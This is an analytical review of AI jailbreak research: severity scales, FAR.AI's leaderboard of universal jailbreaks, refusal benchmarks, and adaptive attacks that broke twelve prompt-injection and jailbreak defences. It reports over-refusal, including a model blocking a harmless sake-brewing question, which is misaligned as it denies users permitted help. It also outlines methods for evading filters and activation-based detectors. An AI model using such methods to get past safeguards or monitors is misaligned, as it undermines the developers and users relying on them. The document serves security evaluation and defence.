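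| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar and says Anthropic may have contributed to the Forum's version, though it found no confirmation. Both documents measure capability gain against a moving baseline. The article's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to take down a website by flooding it with traffic. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless its attack is better than theirs.

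At the top of its capability scale, the Forum compares a jailbreak's output with what the same model could do without safeguards, whereas Anthropic compares it with what human experts can do. The difference could matter for a mediocre model. A jailbreak that removes all of that model's safeguards suggests a 3 when measured against the unguarded model, but a 0 when measured against existing tools, because it adds nothing to them. The 0 presumably takes precedence, since the Forum treats capability gain as a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. For a frontier model, the two comparisons mostly give the same result.

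The Forum also warns against treating a score of zero as harmless, because it means that ordinary measures, such as a platform's usage policies and standard security ratings, should deal with the finding. Anthropic's label for the same result, "informational", sounds more dismissive. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then, so it is too early to know whether two companies would give the same jailbreak the same score. This is the obvious thing to test, because a company has an interest in giving a jailbreak of its own model a low score.

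### Reporting a jailbreak

Researchers who find jailbreaks have complained about that interest for some time. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, gives the tester's side. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He reports that even with those contacts, laboratories listen to him but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on it. Researchers without his connections have fewer options. According to Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier vendors with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and both have bounty programmes for output related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

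As part of the June settlement, Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, apply provisional countermeasures immediately against the most severe class of jailbreak, and notify the government of significant ones. This addresses part of the complaint, but only for Anthropic's models. Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks count as severe, though a shared scale would give researchers definite grounds to dispute its decisions.

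The scales may give researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score if it is posted on a forum. This reflects the risk, since a published jailbreak is more dangerous. But if developers handle reports in order of severity, a researcher who keeps a technique confidential will tend to wait longer, and could get the report handled sooner by publishing.

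## FAR.AI's leaderboard: what it costs to find a working jailbreak

A severity score rates one jailbreak of one model, but anyone choosing between models, or writing rules that apply to all of them, needs to compare the models' safeguards. The easiest way is to send every model the same dangerous questions and count the refusals.

### Counting refusals

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a test of this kind, the Safety Index, which the company launched on 1 December. The index combines five sets of questions, four of which (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) come from public tests. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse requests that use common jailbreaking techniques. The questions cover harms that nearly everybody condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse. The company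 left bias and political slant for later versions because the right answers there are a matter of judgement.

A table of refusals alone would put a model that refused everything at the top. The index therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type, and combines the refusal rate on harmful requests (R) with the rate of help on harmless ones (C) in a mean that gives refusals more weight. How much this hurts a model that always refuses depends on the kind of mean. Suppose refusals get twice the weight in an ordinary average:

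(2R + C) / 3

A model that refuses everything then scores 67 per cent, more than the 65 per cent for a model that refuses half the harmful requests and helps with 95 per cent of the harmless ones. A harmonic mean with the same weights, 3 / (2/R + 1/C), would give the first model zero and the second 59 per cent. Scale AI's *Fortress*, evidently the basis of FORTRESS-AA, reports separate scores for risky answers and needless refusals, so it doesn't have to choose an average.

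Questions that sound dangerous but aren't are a good way to catch needless refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that mixes such questions with similar but unsafe ones, so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

The leading models score similarly on tests of this sort. In *A Safety Report*, an evaluation of 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has an average safe rate of 91.59 per cent on standard benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 88.06 per cent. But most questions in a refusal benchmark are asked only once, whereas an attacker keeps trying after a refusal.

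*AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduced a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The benchmark grades each system on plain requests and again under attack, and MLCommons calls the drop between the two the resilience gap. None of the 39 systems MLCommons tested did better under attack than on plain requests, and none got a security grade above "Good". A small gap doesn't by itself show that a system is secure, because a system that already answers every dangerous plain request can't do any worse under attack.

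### How the same models can change places

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the questions. HarmBench is a well-known set of 400 harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and scores the replies with its own classifier, while Stanford's HELM leaderboard sends the requests unmodified and uses a different classifier. Two companies could therefore both quote a "HarmBench score" from very different tests.

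Cisco's researchers found that a model's ranking can change a lot with the type of attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that they attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and then with whole conversations. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 per cent to 73 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8 per cent. Switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, roughly halved the success rate against it from 88 per cent.

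Changing the judge can also change how models rank, even when the attacks stay the same. Many academic studies have counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply opens with something like "Sure, I can help with that". This no longer works, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, because OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which go along with a request but leave out the dangerous part. For example, someone who asks how to build explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians.

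Suppose Model A refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests and answers the other 20 in full, while Model B refuses 30, gives safe completions to 60 and answers 10 in full. If a judge checks only the opening words for a refusal, the attack success rate is 20 per cent against A and 70 per cent against B. If it checks for dangerous content, the rates are 20 and 10 per cent, and B ranks as more secure.

### Fifteen hundred attacks from 67 parts

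FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether an attacker using known jailbreak techniques can find one that works across a whole subject. It ranks four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so their result applies to the version released after the model's withdrawal, with the extra classifier.

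They began by breaking jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, almost none of which work alone. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for instance inside a piece of fiction or an unfinished document. Another 21 add pressure or context, such as a claim of authority. Seventeen change the form of the request, and six are prewritten follow-up messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer. Most blocks come from published papers, code repositories and internet forums, but the team adapted them because developers patch their models against prompts that circulate widely. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that many of the most effective techniques aren't technical, and compared them to "social engineering a rather credulous individual".

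The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI's software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more from blocks that tend to work. The red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to any model or subject. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies about evenly.

The team wrote 360 harmful goals as targets for the jailbreaks, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half are technical requests for information that is dangerous whatever reason the user gives. The other half state a harmful purpose openly. Two outside experts rated each technical goal. They agreed less in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial and educational ones, but the tested models, when asked, classed nearly all the goals as harmful.

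Running 1,500 attacks on 360 goals against four models would take more than two million prompts, so Timm and colleagues narrowed down the attacks in three rounds. Each attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals in a field, then on at least half of 24 new goals. They tested the remaining attacks on all 72 goals in the field, and an attack that succeeded on at least 75 per cent counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and field. The first round probably eliminates few good attacks, because one that works on 75 per cent of goals has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8.

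The 75 per cent rule counts only dependable attacks, so it can rank models differently from an average success rate. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks works 60 per cent of the time on one model. Its average is 60 per cent, but it has no universal jailbreaks. If 20 of the attacks work 80 per cent of the time on a second model and the other 980 never work, that model has 20 universal jailbreaks and an average of only 1.6 per cent. A patient criminal might do better with the first model, because they can start with any attack and try another if it fails. The count of universal jailbreaks is more relevant to someone who wants a single prompt to reuse or pass on.

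### Checking the judge

Three automated evaluators, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored every reply. One judged how fully the reply complied, and another whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal. The third measured how much of a prepared list of harmful details for that goal the reply covered. A reply had to pass all three to count as a success, but none checked whether the details were correct.

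To test this judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. Where a second person labelled the same reply, the two mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80). The judge's verdict differed from the human label on 84 replies. Other reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judge on 18, which raised the agreement between judge and humans from 86 to 89 per cent. This recheck could only raise the figure, because nobody re-examined the replies on which the judge and the human had agreed but may both have been wrong.

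After this correction, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless replies and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks, so its errors mostly make models look safer. Timm and colleagues take this as a reason to think there are more jailbreaks than they counted. That seems right, but the misses may keep more jailbreaks below the 75 per cent threshold than the overall figure suggests. In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If it missed a third of the successes of every attack, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score 67 per cent and fall below the threshold.

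The judge's miss rate can't be that high for every attack, because ten attacks passed the biology test on Grok 4.3, an older model the team also tested. The misses may be mostly half-useful answers, which a strong jailbreak seldom produces. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11 per cent.

The human check also covered only one of the four ranked models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other hand-labelled replies came from Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The reviewers found no real jailbreaks among the 200 replies from the Claude and GPT models, so nobody knows how often the judge would miss one in replies from those developers' models.

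### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |

The split is much wider than in any of the refusal benchmarks. Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. An attacker with some experience would hardly need to search for one. The expert's attacks also worked across several fields more often, but they mainly exploited the same weak spots as the random attacks. Across the ten combinations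 of these two models and the five fields, the success rates of random and expert attacks rose and fell together (a rank correlation of 0.93).

An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in at least one field cost $58. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, wrongly suggests that the attack worked in every field. It can't have, since neither Grok nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology.

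When the team asked each question ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the 180 technical goals, seven of them radiological or nuclear. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for one cybersecurity goal. That reply may be the judge's error, but it seems inconsistent with the claim in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* that the two strongest models "did not fail once".

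Newer models were not always better defended. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, however, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, and random search found more overall. The company had presumably worked on biology but not on the other fields. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tested two weeks before their successors, had no universal jailbreaks either.

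### Where the dollar figures come from

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it had spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker who stops after finding one would spend.

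Their imaginary attacker works through the candidates in random order. Each candidate first gets 8 questions. If it succeeds on at least half, the attacker runs it on up to 103 questions to confirm that it is universal, and stops at the first one that passes. (With 103 questions, an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time, and at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting one that works only 75 per cent of the time.) The expected cost is

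c × n × (V / W) × D

Here c is the average price of one attempt and V is the number of candidates. W is the number of candidates expected to pass both tests, which FAR.AI gets by adding up each candidate's chance of passing. So V / W is roughly how many candidates the attacker must try. The average number of questions per candidate is

n = 8 + s × (103 - 8)

where s is the average chance of passing the 8-question screen. For example, if an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen and 20 out of 1,000 should pass both tests, then n is 17.5, the attacker tries about 50 candidates, and the cost before any correction is $87.50.

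D corrects for duplicates. Ten working jailbreaks may be ten different ideas or one idea in ten wrappings. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring blocks common to all candidates. If k attacks are equally likely to succeed and every pair has the same overlap r, the correction reduces to

D = 1 + (k - 1) × r

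For ten attacks, D is 1 if none of them overlap and 5.5 if each pair has an overlap of one half, which makes the estimated cost 5.5 times as high.

With the correction, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. The correction can also change the order of the fields. In FAR.AI's announcement, cybersecurity is the cheapest field for Grok, at an average of $24. In the corrected estimates, it is the most expensive of the four fields where Grok was jailbroken, at $206, probably because many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks are near-copies.

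Duplicates don't seem to make a random search any harder, though. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work, the next draw has a 6.3 per cent chance of success whether or not those 63 resemble one another. D seems more useful to the developer as a rough guide to how many separate weaknesses need fixing, since one good fix might be enough for ten copies of the same weakness.

When the search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then replaces W with 3, using the "rule of three" from statistics. If the expected number of successes were 3 or more, the chance of seeing none would be at most about 5 per cent (e^-3). This gives the figure of $14,200, which Timm and colleagues describe as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 per cent confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists.

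That figure deserves less trust than the counts. The appendix gives the same $14,200 for an attacker who screens candidates with 8 questions and for one who tests every candidate on all 103. By the formula, screening should greatly lower the bound when almost everything fails, since most candidates would be tested on 8 questions instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, the bound for the one who does would be nearer $1,100. The appendix also gives the same bound for biology on Grok and Gemini, although the four models presumably don't cost the same to query.

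The "hundredfold" gap in FAR.AI's publicity depends on comparing this $14,200 lower bound with the $58 average. For an attacker who skips the screening, the appendix gives costs of $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini in the fields where they broke. By those figures, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok and at least 2 to 7 times as much as Gemini, and the true gaps could be far larger. The ranking stays the same whichever way the team calculates the costs.

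### What no successes in 1,000 attempts excludes

The zero results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't depend on assumptions about prices. If a share p of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random draws would all fail with probability (1 - p)^1000, which is below 5 per cent when p is above 0.3 per cent. The Wilson interval, which FAR.AI uses for its error bars, gives a slightly more cautious limit of 0.38 per cent. This is good evidence that, by the judge's measure of success, fewer than about 4 in 1,000 such combinations work on either model, compared with 63 in 1,000 on Grok 4.5.

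If 0.3 per cent of the 100 million combinations of FAR.AI's components worked, they would include 300,000 universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. The limit is also looser for any single technique, because each core strategy appeared in only about 43 of the random attacks. A strategy that succeeded in 5 per cent of its combinations would go undetected about one time in nine.

The expert's 500 failures tighten this somewhat. Combinations the expert chose were universal jailbreaks about twelve times as often as random ones on Grok, and more than twenty times as often on Gemini. If the expert's choices were also at least twelve times as likely to work on the stronger models, zero successes in 500 would suggest that fewer than 1 in 2,000 random combinations work on them. But nobody has shown that the expert's experience carries over to models on which nothing worked, and it may well not.

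These numbers don't show how many attacks built in other ways would work. According to Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in a matter of weeks. That is compatible with the zeros, because the expert would use attacks that FAR.AI's software didn't try.

### What the test leaves out

The largest omission is adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI deliberately left out. It used only static attacks, and even the follow-up messages were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall, but searching against a live target for every attack and goal would have cost too much. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with zeros.

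The study measures only the cost of searching for a jailbreak, not an attacker's other costs. Its estimates treat FAR.AI's software as free, although somebody had to build it, and leave out the expert's time and any accounts that a provider closes. On the other hand, an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse and share it, so the cost per harmful answer may be close to zero.

A cheap jailbreak also does not necessarily give much help. FAR.AI did not measure capability gain, which counts most in the Frontier Model Forum's rating. A jailbroken model may also give worse answers, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent in one case, but researchers at Anthropic later found almost no loss in recent frontier models. Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on the tax for safety. That seems prudent, but it is still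 unclear how many of Grok's 448 jailbreaks would produce instructions that work.

The test also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis set out to avoid this problem. It matters particularly for Fable 5, because its outer safeguards blocked every plain harmful request before the model had generated anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's outer safeguards did the same for most biological and cyber requests but hardly any chemical ones, which were refused later. Gleave reports that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classed this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. Part of Fable 5's score may have come from such broad blocking, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much this hinders honest users.

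FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, and it gave the companies an unredacted version of the study before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the firms that give it access. But other rankings that use different methods gave similar results. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) placed Fable 5 at the top of its August security table and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In Cisco's tests of earlier models, a version of Grok was the easiest to break through conversation, and the Claude models stayed between 11 and 16 per cent. Cisco and F5 sell security products, so they have interests too, though these don't obviously favour Anthropic.

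### Whether the gap is a choice

FAR.AI published its ranking with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks should reliably get dangerous, usable help from a model in the five fields. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but that failing it shows the model lacks defences competitors already use. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs separately, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks.

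*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." This claim has good support as an explanation of the gap between the four models. Two companies had closed the holes that the other two had left open, using methods they had described publicly. Grok's and Gemini's safeguards held in biology but failed in neighbouring fields, which is hard to explain if their developers didn't know how to build them. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models secure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) found that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributes the improvements to engineering effort.

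A later, undated edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, which is some sign that a developer can catch up. F5 uses its own attacks, so Grok 4.7 might still fail FAR.AI's test. A pass on a repeat of that test would also need careful interpretation, because developers can request the unredacted study and train their models against the blocks it contains.

"Choice" understates the difficulty, however. By FAR.AI's own account, the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and repair. If the sentence means that any developer could choose to have a secure model, it goes well beyond the evidence, which covers only resistance to a set of fixed attacks that FAR.AI itself calls a floor.

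Gleave worked on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand deliberate attack) for a decade, and for most of that time he thought the problem was unsolvable. He now believes that defenders have the advantage in one area, preventing language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. Such an attack has to achieve much more than one on an image classifier, which an attacker can fool with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. The language model has to understand a harmful request and work on it for thousands of words, while a monitor can read what it writes. Gleave finds it especially hard to stop a jailbroken model from mentioning the harmful plan in its reasoning, so if he could have only one defence, he would have the model reason before answering and would monitor the transcript.

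The argument is plausible for long instructions for making a weapon, but weaker where a short answer is enough or where the harmful text looks like ordinary work. Gleave remains pessimistic about such dual-use requests. A provider can block biology questions broadly, even if this occasionally blocks a harmless user such as a sake brewer. He argues that it can't do the same with programming, because writing malicious software that hides in an operating system is much like writing a driver, and the companies make their money from coding.

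## Twelve published defences against attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's leaderboard left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can read about a defence, probe it and adjust after the defender has committed to a design. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried such attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past all twelve, in most cases more than 90 per cent of the time.

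### What the defences do

Three of the twelve defences only change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on task. RPO, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, adds a protective prompt that its designers optimised automatically against known attacks.

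Another three retrain the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also learn to resist attacks it hasn't seen. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign for prompt injection.

Four of the twelve defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Each is a separate classifier that looks for planted instructions. The first three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google hasn't published the design of Model Armor.

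The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the untrusted text has presumably taken control of it. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text, since the user's request was missing from the second run.

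### How the attackers adapted

All the attacks followed the same basic loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. This continues until one works or the budget runs out.

Reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own scores, broke RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. A method that uses the target's internal gradients also worked on RPO. An automated search, in which a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, broke the other eight. More than 500 people also took part as attackers in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

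The automated attackers had generous access. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and its scores used the target model's word probabilities, which a commercial chatbot may not reveal. Against the filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence that a text was malicious. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, while the reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts each. Competitors didn't know that a defence might be in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which somebody who plants an email in a stranger's inbox normally can't see.

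Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as is standard in security research. They studied whether each defence works, and explicitly did not study how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day should not count as secure.

Automated scoring was not always reliable. One attacking model got high scores against StruQ by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

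### The results

MetaSecAlign's designers reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI also used, succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Data Sentinel's designers reported that it detected almost all attacks, but the trained attacker made the model do a different task from the one it was given, with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Attack success rates were 98 per cent against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

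For the defences that can be added to any agent, the clearest comparison comes from trying them on the same model. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
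| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the attacker's effort. Even so, the attacker needed only about one extra query to defeat the two prompting defences. PIGuard did best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, and nobody knows how much of its resistance would remain if its owner tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

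On Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, the search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time, even though the attacking model had no information about how the defence worked. When the researchers supplied that information, the attacking model soon found texts that had different effects in MELON's two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted attack better than the other models. The search succeeded on 75 per cent of scenarios with no defence and on between 47 and 81 per cent with a defence. The lowest figure was for Spotlighting, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also let the search succeed against GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, but they didn't test this.

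On the 29 scenarios that both the automated search and the human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This compares a single run of the search with up to several hundred people. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

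### Why a fixed test misleads

A defence can be fitted to the attacks its designers already know. RPO optimised its protective prompt against a collection of earlier attacks, and the three training defences learnt from examples. Good results on similar attacks then show that the fitting worked. Partial success on familiar cases is useful in most of machine learning, but an attacker will look for unfamiliar ones.

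Fixed attacks also become less effective as models change. In the AgentDojo tests, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Someone testing a useless defence on GPT-5 Mini with this attack would have measured a 0 per cent success rate and might have published it as evidence that the defence worked. Jain, Hartmann and Li write in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected before the evaluation.

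Even a test with an adaptive attacker can overstate a model's security if the attacker is weak. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of an attacking model share notes while looking for a prompt injection, on 100 simulated tasks. In their main comparison, three models from Google's smaller Flash series found nothing that worked on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model, within 150 queries per task. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded on 13 of the 100 tasks, and on 34 with the full budget of 320 queries.

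Researchers had learnt much of this from work on image classifiers, years before anyone was defending chatbots. In the 2010s, they found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Other researchers proposed defences, often at leading conferences, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting such images. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave little lasting protection, but generating new attacks against the model throughout training did help.

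Image defences were easy to test thoroughly because a program that needed little computing power could find working attacks far better than any person. Text is harder to search because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, and in 2025 the best attackers on language models were still people. Nasr and colleagues thought that tests of language-model defences had become worse than tests of image defences ten years earlier, since many researchers reused old lists of prompts. The advantage of human attackers may be shrinking. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected from human competitors now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models, while their own automated attacker still succeeds.

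### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield shows how a defence can pass an adaptive test and still be weak. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, designed it to inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. JBShield calculates one score for how strongly these indicate harmful content and another for how strongly they indicate a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if

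s_harm ≥ T_harm and s_jailbreak ≥ T_jailbreak

where the T values are thresholds. On five open-weight models, the full system reduced the average success rate of nine known attacks from 61 to 2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried three attacks that they had modified to evade it. These succeeded 4 per cent of the time or less on average, and never on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) attacked the Llama 3 8B version again with full knowledge of the design. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so an attacker needs to lower just one. The first attack focused on weakening the model's tendency to refuse and produced harmful answers without detection on only 6 of 100 requests. A second version targeted the detector's harm score and succeeded on 47.

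Derya and Sunar report a success rate of 53.4 per cent for their final attack, which combined the two aims, and 50 per cent for the second. These rates count only the requests for which the search produced a candidate (88 for the final attack and 94 for the second). Both attacks succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, so combining the aims seems to have added little. The increase from 6 successes with the first attack to 47 is more important, because JBShield was the same in both cases and a tester who had stopped after the first attack would have reported a fairly strong defence. JBShield's second stage adjusts the activations to steer the model back towards a safe answer. With that stage also running, the combined attack still succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time.

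They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and the last five pieces of text in the prompt. The detector compares the resulting 15 numbers with the patterns for ordinary harmless requests and for plain harmful ones, which the model can usually refuse by itself, and flags a prompt that resembles neither. With the threshold set to flag about 5 per cent of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield.

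Derya and Sunar also attacked their own replacement for JBShield. The better of two new attacks, both designed with full knowledge of the detector, succeeded 7 per cent of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since weakening the refusal makes the activations look less like those of a harmless prompt.

Derya and Sunar's explanation is plausible, and unlike Zhang and colleagues, they describe their attacks in enough detail for others to improve on them. But the 7 per cent comes from a search by the people who designed the defence. They capped it at 600 steps per request, and the average of about 515 suggests that most attempts reached the cap. The new detector also missed 42 per cent of prompts from PAIR, an automated method from 2023 that writes fluent jailbreaks and was not designed to target this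 defence. That figure includes prompts that didn't lead to a harmful answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7 per cent. It does suggest that attacks written in natural sentences could do better than the ones Derya and Sunar tried. They tested only Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards.

### From broken defences to insecure products

Defences that looked nearly unbreakable failed once a capable attacker tried to break them. Since commercial products use the same kinds of defence, one could argue that they are probably insecure too, whatever success rates their developers report.

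The first premise is well supported, although the size of the failure varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a separate test of several defences on a small open-weight model. Averaged across the defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8 per cent. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50 per cent of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done well against fixed attacks. That is a serious failure rate for software that handles email, but it is far below the 71 to 96 per cent that Nasr and colleagues found for the same three defences with different models and attackers.

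These results are harder to apply to products, because Nasr and colleagues tested most of the defences one at a time and many were research prototypes (Model Armor, which Google sells, is an exception). A provider can combine several layers, but the AgentDojo tests also covered some combinations, with the add-on defences placed on top of MetaSecAlign. The second layer reduced the search's success rate from 96 per cent against MetaSecAlign alone to 82 per cent with Model Armor and 64 per cent with PIGuard, which is still far too high.

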